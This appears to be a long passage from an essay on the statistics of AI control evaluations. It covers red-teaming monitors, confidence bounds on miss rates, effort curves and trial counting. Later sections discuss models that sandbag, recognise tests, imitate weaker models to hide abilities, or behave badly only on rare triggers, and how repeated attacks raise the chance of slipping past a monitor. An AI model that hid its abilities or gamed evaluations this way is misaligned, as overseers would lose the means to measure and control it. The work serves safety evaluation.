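Evaluators could test a control red team in much the same way. They would make several copies of the monitor and alter some of them to give low suspicion scores to any work with a chosen property, leaving them otherwise unchanged. The red team would attack the copies under the usual rules without knowing which had a planted blind spot. If it missed the blind spots, its 4 per cent against the real monitor would be weak evidence that the monitor is good. The evaluators would need some blind spots that are harder to find than others. They would also need a crude attacker to take the place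 of random guessing, such as a model that submits attacks without studying the monitor.

Three of the 13 defences included a detector for suspicious pictures, making them the closest parallel to a monitor. An attack that ignores the detector can pass an ordinary control if the detector rarely flags anything in the modified problem. The researchers therefore added a reversed control, in which the attack had to produce a picture that the detector would reject. The second of the two defences they broke themselves had a detector. Its original evaluation failed both controls because the attack ignored the detector. A better attack cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

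The reversed control would not work well on a monitor, because anyone can get flagged by attacking crudely. Evaluators could instead plant different blind spots in two copies of the monitor. If the red team settles on the same attacks against both, it probably isn't using what it learns about the monitor.

Planted weaknesses are less convincing for monitors than for image classifiers. The permitted alterations to a picture form a well-defined set that a computer can sample from, but nobody can list all the ways to sabotage a codebase. Evaluators can plant only the blind spots they think of, and a red team with a similar background is likely to think of them too. Each planted weakness also works only once per team, because people remember what they found. The next section calculates how many a team must find for the result to be informative.

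When a red team passes its controls, the result applies only to the monitor it was tested against. Zimmermann and colleagues write that the strength of an attack "is not an absolute value", because different defences obstruct different attacks. If the company changes the monitor substantially, the red team needs new controls.

### How much a lack of effort can hide

When a model plays the attacker, its results depend on how well evaluators draw out its abilities through prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. The best-known case of weak elicitation is from 2024, when better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow test from 5 per cent to as much as 100. Barnett and Thiergart suggested at the time, very tentatively, that later models might need less help of this kind.

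Later evidence gives that hope little support. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five recent models on general office and research tasks using three scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and steer it through a task). On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, or by 14 points if they are counted as failures. Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from a better scaffold on these questions, although Starace had predicted before collecting any data that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. One of the scaffolds also came with different tools, so its design may not explain the whole gap. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on software repair tasks with light elicitation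 and 62.2 per cent with more thorough elicitation.

Other measurements show larger gaps. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office work in simulated workspaces. With little guidance, they completed 0 to 8 per cent of the tasks, and many runs ended within three steps because the models lacked information about their surroundings. With added instructions and reference material, they completed 39 to 63 per cent, and the top five models were within 10 points of one another. Riegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's pass rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on the software around it.

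Evaluators sometimes stop too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so tests with a fixed budget underestimate capability by more with each generation. In earlier tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, but evaluators need many runs.

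None of these studies measured attacks on a monitor, and extra compute does not help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues gave models hundreds of times the usual number of tokens on medical questions, and the average gain was only 0.3 points. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can also check its work, so a test with a small compute budget probably understates what such an attacker could do. If the model also underperforms on purpose, the test would understate its ability further.

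OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Under the policy, evaluators should aim to extract as much capability from the model as the expected adversary could. They use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they match their effort to the adversary's likely access. For example, if the company plans to release the model's weights, evaluators should also try training the model further.

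AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, objects that the whole point of these evaluations is to put an upper bound on capabilities. This is right about the decision itself, since a company that clears a model has to believe that the model falls below some threshold. But a company can allow for uncertainty by acting before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity. A company using control evaluations could likewise strengthen its monitoring when it can no longer rule out a miss rate above its limit.

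### Plotting results against effort

Evaluators can look for signs that a search ended too soon by plotting the best miss rate found so far against the effort spent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which studied AI agents for computer security, recommends working out what each completed run would have scored if it had stopped earlier, so that each point doesn't need a separate experiment. A red team that keeps a dated record of its attempts can do the same.

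If the curve is still rising at the end, more effort would probably have raised the lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (y at full budget − y at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The quantity g is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in effort would add to the best miss rate if the curve kept its present slope. A curve counts as level if g is below 1. Suppose a red team's best miss rate was 18 per cent after 500 attempts and 20 per cent after 1,000. Then g is 2 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 6.6, and the search has not levelled off. The standard is strict for a small test. If each miss rate comes from 200 attacks, one extra miss after the last doubling of effort adds half a point and puts g at about 1.7, so the curve counts as level only if that doubling added no misses.

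Effort is plotted on a logarithmic scale because gains often shrink as effort grows. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If a red team gains 3 percentage points per doubling, it gains 21 points between its first attempt and its 128th, but only 3 from the next 128. On a linear scale, the curve seems to flatten, even though the next doubling would add as much as the last.

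A curve can also level off because the test stopped the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on turns or time can produce a plateau unrelated to the model's ability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Pro gained almost nothing from a larger budget on a set of security tasks. It had run under a low spending limit, so the evaluators could not tell from their records what it would have done with a much larger budget.

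Software testers have a related problem with fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. Applied to a red team, the estimate would be

chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of attack ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ attempts made.

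If 1,000 attempts turned up five kinds of successful attack exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is about 0.5 per cent. Related estimates worked reasonably well in Böhme's tests on six programs. But the method treats attempts as random draws from the same source, whereas a red team learns as it goes and may change its approach completely. The estimate also covers only attacks that the same searcher could find.

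Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, question how reliable estimates of a fuzzer's maximum coverage are. They also find it unsatisfactory to treat the level at which a fuzzer's results flatten out as the true maximum, because each new discovery is so much harder than the last. One check they propose is to regroup the records, for instance into hours instead of quarter-hours, and confirm that the estimate stays the same. A red team could try this with days and weeks.

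Even a real plateau shows only the limit of the attacker that was tested. MIRI found that performance levelled off at some token budget for models from every release period it examined, but models trained with more compute scored higher at any budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The same model can also do better by using its effort differently. On the medical questions, where longer runs added almost nothing, letting models revise their answers raised the success rate by about 14 points.

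When a red team's results level off, the team has probably exhausted its current approach. Before concluding that the monitor has few weaknesses left, evaluators should start again with a different attacker, such as another model, another set of tools or people with a different background. If the new attacker soon does better, the plateau reflected the first team's limits. If several dissimilar attackers level off at about the same miss rate, the case for the monitor is stronger, though the attackers may all have overlooked the same weakness.

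## How much a count of caught and missed attacks supports

Even a strong red team can test its attacks only a limited number of times. Suppose it settles on one strategy and tries it on 60 tasks, and the monitor catches every attack. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because a monitor that misses one such attack in a hundred would catch all 60 about 55 per cent of the time.

Evaluators can work out how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the monitor misses a share p of these attacks and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent for n = 60 gives

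p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9 per cent.

If a test of 60 attacks shows no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is 4.9 per cent, because at any higher rate a test of that size would show at least one miss more than 95 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, here 5 per cent.

This bounds m(a, M), the miss rate of the one strategy tested, on tasks like those in the test. It does not limit what a better attacker could achieve, so V(s, M) still has no upper bound, no matter how many trials the team runs.

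Sampling error also affects the lower bounds. If a strategy gets 60 of 200 attacks past the monitor, the measured miss rate is 30 per cent, but the lower bound on the true rate at 95 per cent confidence is only about 25 per cent. If the monitor misses 8 of 200, the measured rate is 4 per cent and the upper bound for that strategy is about 7 per cent.

The textbook error bar is unsuitable for small tests. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), using the measured rate for p, so when there are no misses its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated tests where they knew the true value. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard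 alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval over the exact method, which they consider wider than necessary. The exact method gave the 4.9 per cent above, and its extra width is acceptable for a company deciding whether a monitor is safe. The choice hardly matters in this example, since a Bayesian calculation that starts with all miss rates equally likely gives 4.8 per cent.

### Errors in the counting

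Someone also has to decide whether each unflagged attack would really have worked. If α is the true share of attacks that work and go unflagged, the share that a judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly accepts) × (1 − α).

Suppose α is 2 per cent, and the judge counts 90 per cent of real successes and 5 per cent of failures as successes. The reported rate will be 6.7 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes will be false. When real successes are rare, false ones can outnumber them even if the judge misclassifies only a small share of failures.

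*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In its example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. The judge still reports success rates of 60 and 46 per cent, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. A red team comparing two monitors, or two attackers, should therefore check the judge separately on each.

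Adding more AI judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Why the best-looking attack needs a second test

Red teams rarely test just one strategy. Suppose a team tries 50, each on 20 tasks, and the monitor's true miss rate is 5 per cent for all of them. Any one strategy has a 7.5 per cent chance of getting at least 3 of its 20 attacks through. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

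1 − 0.925⁵⁰ ≈ 98 per cent.

So the team will almost certainly have a strategy with a measured miss rate of 15 per cent or more, three times the true rate. In 55 per cent of cases, its best strategy will show at least 4 misses in 20. Someone who ignored the other 49 strategies would calculate from those 4 misses, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate was at least 7 per cent. That bound should be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, but it would be wrong 55 per cent of the time.

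Picking the best performer biases its observed result upwards, which invalidates the usual measures of uncertainty (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*). Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the ranking of language models, attributes it to sampling noise and concludes that private tests have it too.

The effect can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. When each choice depended on 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

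A valid lower bound therefore needs fresh trials. The red team chooses its best strategy, runs it on tasks that played no part in the choice, and reports only the new count. If the strategy that scored 4 out of 20 gets 10 of 200 attacks through, the lower bound is about 2.7 per cent. If it gets 40 through, the new trials confirm the first result and the lower bound is about 15 per cent. If the result is poor, the team can't test its second choice on the same 200 tasks and report the better of the two, because that is another selection.

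Fresh trials remove the bias but leave ordinary sampling error. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items estimated the gain correctly on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that needs no fresh trials. A cruder correction divides the 5 per cent allowance for error among all 50 strategies. A best result of 4 in 20 then supports a lower bound of only about 2.3 per cent, which is valid but too low to be very useful.

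A strong attack should also work on tasks that weren't used to develop it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of whether outsiders could redirect an AI agent. CAISI's red team developed attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured their success on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

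Selection can also happen within a single case, when an attacker gets many tries and only the best one counts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The evaluators had given the higher-scoring method 392 tries at each goal and counted it successful if any try worked, while the other method got one try. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times each and reached 83 per cent, not far below the 88 per cent published for the best of 17 specialised methods. A high success rate may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the attacker's skill.

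### What a clean result can certify

A confidence bound gives the rates compatible with a result. A company deciding whether to use a model also needs to know how far the result should change its mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate p₁. Under the other, it does so at an acceptable rate p₀. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

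Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the odds after a clean result. If Λ₀ is 1, the result provides no evidence about the risk. The closer Λ₀ is to zero, the more reassuring the result is.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. This rules out a rate of 1 per cent at that confidence level, but does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, for which Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds between those two rates would put the probability of the higher one at about 43 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would give no harmful responses in 59.4 per cent of such tests.

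| Elevated harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Likelihood ratio, if half that rate is acceptable | Prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 0.0014 per cent. Kaur suggests that developers should stop asking for larger tests of such rare harms and rely on other evidence.

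How far the odds need to shift depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose the odds start even and using an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. The clean result must then shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

Kaur also claims that at a rate of 1 per cent, a clean result from 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. The arithmetic is right, but both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, and the single harm is only the weaker of the two. This is because the elevated-risk hypothesis predicts about five harmful responses at that rate, while the acceptable one predicts two or three. On whether the model can produce the harm at all, Kaur acknowledges that one reproducible example is nearly conclusive. A clean record is almost no evidence that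 it cannot.

The same formula works for missed attacks, with miss rates in place of harm rates. Suppose a company would accept a miss rate of 5 per cent but not 10. Catching all of 60 independent attacks that use one strategy gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.04 for a 10 per cent miss rate against a 5 per cent one, for that strategy. Control evaluations can often run enough trials of a strategy, and finding the right strategy is harder. If a single missed attack could be catastrophic, though, the acceptable miss rate may be so low that running enough trials is again the obstacle.

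The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of input sets no upper limit on harm from another, unless there is a reason to link the two. When Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real users, the requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the questions. This is unsurprising because most users are not attackers. Kaur had no large sample of real attacks to compare with the requests.

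### What counts as one trial

All these calculations require independent trials, and a raw count of attempts often overstates the number of independent trials. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the results of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial, because a mistaken idea about the monitor at the start may have spoiled them all. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur regards counting such linked attempts as separate trials as the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

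Similar cases cause a milder version of the problem. Evaluators often make test cases from templates, and a monitor that catches one version of an attack will probably catch the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 60 attacks in the opening example were really six versions of each of ten attacks, with ρ = 0.2. The 60 trials are then worth 30, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 4.9 to about 9.5 per cent. This is only an approximation. Modelling the groups directly, with one common statistical model (the beta-binomial), gives about 7.3 per cent. If the six versions always had the same result, only ten trials would count and the bound would be 26 per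 cent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error on real tests grows when the calculation accounts for related questions. It tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, which is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions. On two other tests, it grew by 10 and 88 per cent. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as separate draws. Running one attack ten times on one task shows how consistent the monitor is on that task, but gives little evidence about other tasks.

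Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. From these figures, we can estimate that between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent of prompts can lead to a harmful response. Users receive responses, though, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

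### How much a failed campaign weighs

If a campaign is one trial, a company may have only a handful of them. They can still be informative, because a skilled campaign is much likelier than a single prompt to find a weakness. Kaur generalises the likelihood ratio to

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ,

where q₁ is the chance that a campaign reports a serious weakness when there is one, q₀ is the chance that it reports one when there isn't, and n is now the number of campaigns.

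Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its monitor has a serious weakness. Each campaign has a 40 per cent chance of finding the weakness if it exists, and never reports a false one. If five campaigns find nothing, Λ₀ is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, and the probability of a weakness falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If each campaign had only a 10 per cent chance of finding the weakness, Λ₀ would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the probability would fall to about 37 per cent.

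A campaign's failure to find a weakness is less informative if the campaign often reports weaknesses that don't exist. If it reports a weakness 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent when there isn't, one failure multiplies the odds that there is no weakness by nine. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign instead reports a weakness 85 per cent of the time when there isn't one, five failures shift the odds less than one did before. Confirming every reported weakness with fresh trials keeps the rate of false reports, q₀, low.

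Evaluators can estimate q₁ with positive controls, by counting how many planted weaknesses a red team finds. Small counts again leave a lot of uncertainty. The table shows the lowest q₁ that each count supports at 95 per cent confidence, and how failed campaigns would change even odds at that q₁ if q₀ is zero.

| Planted weaknesses found | q₁ is at least | Chance of a weakness after one failed campaign | After five |
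|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 39% | 9% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% | 34% | 3% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |

A team that finds 4 of 10 planted weaknesses has an estimated q₁ of 40 per cent, but the evaluators can be confident only that q₁ is at least 15 per cent. For them to be confident that it is at least 40 per cent, the team would need to find 4 out of 4, and for at least 90 per cent it would need to find 29 out of 29. Even if the team finds all ten planted weaknesses, there is still a 21 per cent chance that a real weakness exists after a single campaign fails to find one.

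Campaign-level figures are scarce, and the best come from the related task of searching AI models for hidden behaviour that researchers have planted. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator found a model's hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled many investigators' findings found it 42 per cent of the time. If the goal was initially as likely to be present as absent, five failures by the single investigator would leave a 33 per cent chance that it was there, and five by the pooled system would leave 6 per cent. Anthropic cautions that it developed the investigators on the same puzzle it used to test them, so both success rates may be too high.

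*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The test used three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated tool produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A person working with the tool identified all five models correctly, but the tool alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Despite the thousands of transcripts, catching three saboteurs out of three supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 37 per cent, and these saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing. The true q₁ would be lower still for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

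An average q₁ can also mislead, because some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them, 16 times per model with each set of tools. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat tools and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. It found one behaviour, related to animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, a habit of deferring to users, in only 17 of 64.

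Repeated failures to find a weakness are less reassuring when some weaknesses are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all weaknesses are easy, and a campaign finds them 75 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard, and it finds them 5 per cent of the time. The average is still 40 per cent, but five failed campaigns now leave a 28 per cent chance of a weakness, rather than 7 per cent, because any weakness that the first few campaigns missed is probably a hard one.

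A second campaign may be more useful if it is of a different kind from the first. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator transcripts from an automated testing tool called Petri. The investigator's overall success rate dropped to 30.9 per cent, but it found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs. If runs are independent, the chance that both investigations miss that habit is 54 per cent for two ordinary ones, but 26 per cent for an ordinary one and one with Petri transcripts.

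### What happens when the model attacks repeatedly

If the monitor misses 30 per cent of attacks, it will miss five in a row only 0.24 per cent of the time. But if one unnoticed attack is enough to cause the harm, and the model can make all five attempts even after the monitor catches it, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

The model's chance of success therefore depends heavily on what the company does after a catch. If the company stops using the model at the first catch, a model that needs one success has a 30 per cent chance of getting it. If the company dismisses the first catch as an honest mistake and stops at the second, the chance is 51 per cent. For a model that needs five successes in total, dismissing the first catch raises the chance from 0.24 to 1.1 per cent.

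Small errors in the estimated miss rate also grow when causing harm takes several unnoticed attacks. Missing 60 of 200 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of about 24 to 37 per cent. The chance of five attacks in a row going unnoticed then ranges from 0.08 to 0.66 per cent, a factor of eight.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to many attackers, treating every attempt as an opportunity to detect them. With 300 independent projects, each with a 0.24 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is about 52 per cent. If copies of one model run all the projects, however, a single confirmed catch could lead the company to shut down every copy, and the estimate then depends on how quickly the company acts.

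These figures assume that each attack has the same independent chance of getting through, which was far from true in CAISI's tests. On five hijacking tasks, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average with one try and 80 per cent with 25 tries. If every try had had an independent 57 per cent chance, the success rate with 25 tries would have been practically 100 per cent. Repetition helped much less because some tasks were more vulnerable than others.

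*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as tries are added, but the average of that chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly because the hardest problems account for more and more of it.

Unequal miss rates help some attackers and hinder others. Suppose the monitor misses 50 per cent of attacks in half of a company's codebases and 10 per cent in the rest, and the model works in only one codebase.

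| Outcome of five attacks | Every codebase at 30% | Half at 50%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All five go unnoticed | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| At least one goes unnoticed | 83% | 69% |

The average rate is 30 per cent in both columns. A model that needs five unnoticed attacks is over six times as likely to succeed when the rates are unequal, because it may be working in a codebase where the monitor is weak. A model that needs only one is less likely to succeed when the rates are unequal. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk of harms that take one success and underestimates the risk of harms that take several.

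The correct calculation also depends on whether the model stays in one codebase. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts on one case from attempts that each draw a new case. If every attack targets a new, randomly chosen codebase, the average rate applies each time and 0.3⁵ is correct.

Evaluators can test whether misses are independent by running two attacks on each codebase. If they are independent and the miss rate is 30 per cent, both attacks should go unnoticed in 9 per cent of pairs, or about 36 of 400. With the unequal rates in the example, the expected number is 52, and chance would not easily explain a difference that large. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a fuller method that separates variation between test items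 from inconsistency on the same item. In one of its examples, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of questions, but on one set their results varied more between questions and less when they repeated the same question. Evaluators need repeated trials to see this difference, so a test with only one attack per codebase cannot show whether 0.24 per cent is a fair estimate.

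## When the model hides what it can do

To check that a red team attacks at least as well as the untrusted model, evaluators need an upper bound on the model's abilities. The obvious approach is to give both the same tasks, but this fails if the model deliberately underperforms. Suppose the red team completes 40 per cent of a set of practice sabotage tasks, and the model completes 15 per cent but could have completed 60. The model is then the stronger attacker, and evaluators can infer little from a low miss rate on the team's attacks about what the model could get past the monitor.

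Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It is harder to deal with than weak elicitation because better prompts, better tools and bigger budgets help only if the model uses them. If the untrusted model plays the attacker in a control evaluation, it can also spoil the result by submitting poor attacks, and the evaluators will credit the monitor with catching them.

### Recognising a test

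To do badly in tests on purpose but well in real use, a model has to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this. It asked each model to identify which records of conversations and longer tasks came from tests, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would pick out the test about 89 per cent of the time. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have released newer models since.

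These scores are themselves lower bounds. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, reduced the measured score by up to 0.08. The study also measured only what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted and act differently because of it.

Counting how often a model says that it may be in a test doesn't settle that question. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But models that don't reason in writing make such remarks less than 1 per cent of the time, and they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises the possibility that training teaches a model to recognise tests without any reasoning in words, and lists this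 as a significant weakness in Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was safe. Frequent remarks can also prevent a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

### Imitating a weaker model

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran works out what a behavioural test could establish about a model that hides an ability. The theory describes each agent, whether a model or an evaluator, by the inputs it can tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives, so it must reply identically to two inputs it cannot tell apart.

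A sharp agent can therefore imitate a less sharp one exactly. For each input, it works out how the input would look to the less sharp agent and gives the reply that agent would give. No evaluator who sees only their replies can tell the two apart, however sharp the evaluator is. A less sharp agent can't imitate a sharper one in the same way, because an agent that confuses two inputs with different correct answers will get at least one of them wrong.

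Mahran's example uses worked solutions to problems. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer shows each solution to a model, and the model must send back one that looks the same to the judge. Three models take the test:

- The first model can read the reasoning as well as the answer, but always sends back valid reasoning with the same final answer.
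- The second model can read only the answer, and sends back exactly what the first one does.
- The third model also reads only the answer, and mistakes an 8 for a 3.

The first two models pass all 20 cases with identical replies. The third fails whenever it confuses the two digits. If the judge treats failure as a sign of hidden ability, it will suspect only the third model, even though that model is genuinely weak and the first is the one hiding something.

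Now suppose we add a second judge who reads the reasoning. If the first model cooperates, it can send back flawed reasoning when it receives flawed reasoning, which proves that it can tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. If it carries on as before, it fails all ten flawed solutions, as the second model does. Adding the judge lets a willing model prove more, but the two judges still can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one.

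The central result is close to true by definition, since no test based on replies can distinguish two models that always give the same ones. But it corrects a common view of why tests fail to set upper bounds. Barnett and Thiergart emphasised that evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw out an ability. On Mahran's account, trying harder won't help if the model keeps up the imitation. A safety case that uses behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model cooperated.

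The theory simplifies by assuming that the model stays the same throughout the test, remembers nothing from one question to the next, and can tell two inputs apart either perfectly or not at all. The proof shows that a perfect imitation of the weaker model exists, but the model might not be able to compute it or might not know the weaker model well enough to copy it. The theory also covers only which inputs a model can tell apart, and a model that can tell every input apart may still be bad at the task.

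Real imitations are probably imperfect, and the theory is less useful for those. Evaluators can notice an imperfect imitation by testing an input on which the two models reply differently, if they can see the difference. But this shows only that the model is not an exact copy of the weaker one. Any pattern of mistakes could belong to some honest model, so to infer hiding, evaluators need to know how honest models of that strength behave.

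The main theorem also does not cover tests that read a model's internal activity, because they use more than the model's replies. Such a test may reveal a distinction that the model conceals. But if it finds nothing, the distinction may still exist, because the test may give the same reading for two different internal states.

### Behaviour that tests rarely set off

A model can mislead its evaluators without underperforming all the time. It might behave harmlessly except on certain inputs, called triggers, that are rare in tests and common in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the innocent example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it mostly in dry weather but whose owner lives somewhere snowy.

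Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ their share in real use, and L the extra harm that a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Evaluators run m random tests and then estimate the risk in real use. Srivastava proves that, for a safe model or for an unsafe one, their average error will be at least

(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The second factor is the chance that none of the m tests includes a trigger. When none does, the safe and unsafe models give identical results, although their risks in real use differ by at least δL.

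Suppose triggers make up 0.1 per cent of test inputs and 20 per cent of real inputs, and L is 1. The bound on the average error is 4.5 percentage points after 100 tests and 0.25 percentage points after 3,000. The evaluators need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one trigger.

An evaluator that chooses each test based on earlier results still has this problem in the worst case, where the triggers follow no pattern that could guide the search. The bound for such evaluators is (εL ÷ 4) × (1 − mε). The error it guarantees is much smaller, at most 0.025 percentage points in the example, because the bound depends on how common triggers are in tests rather than in real use.

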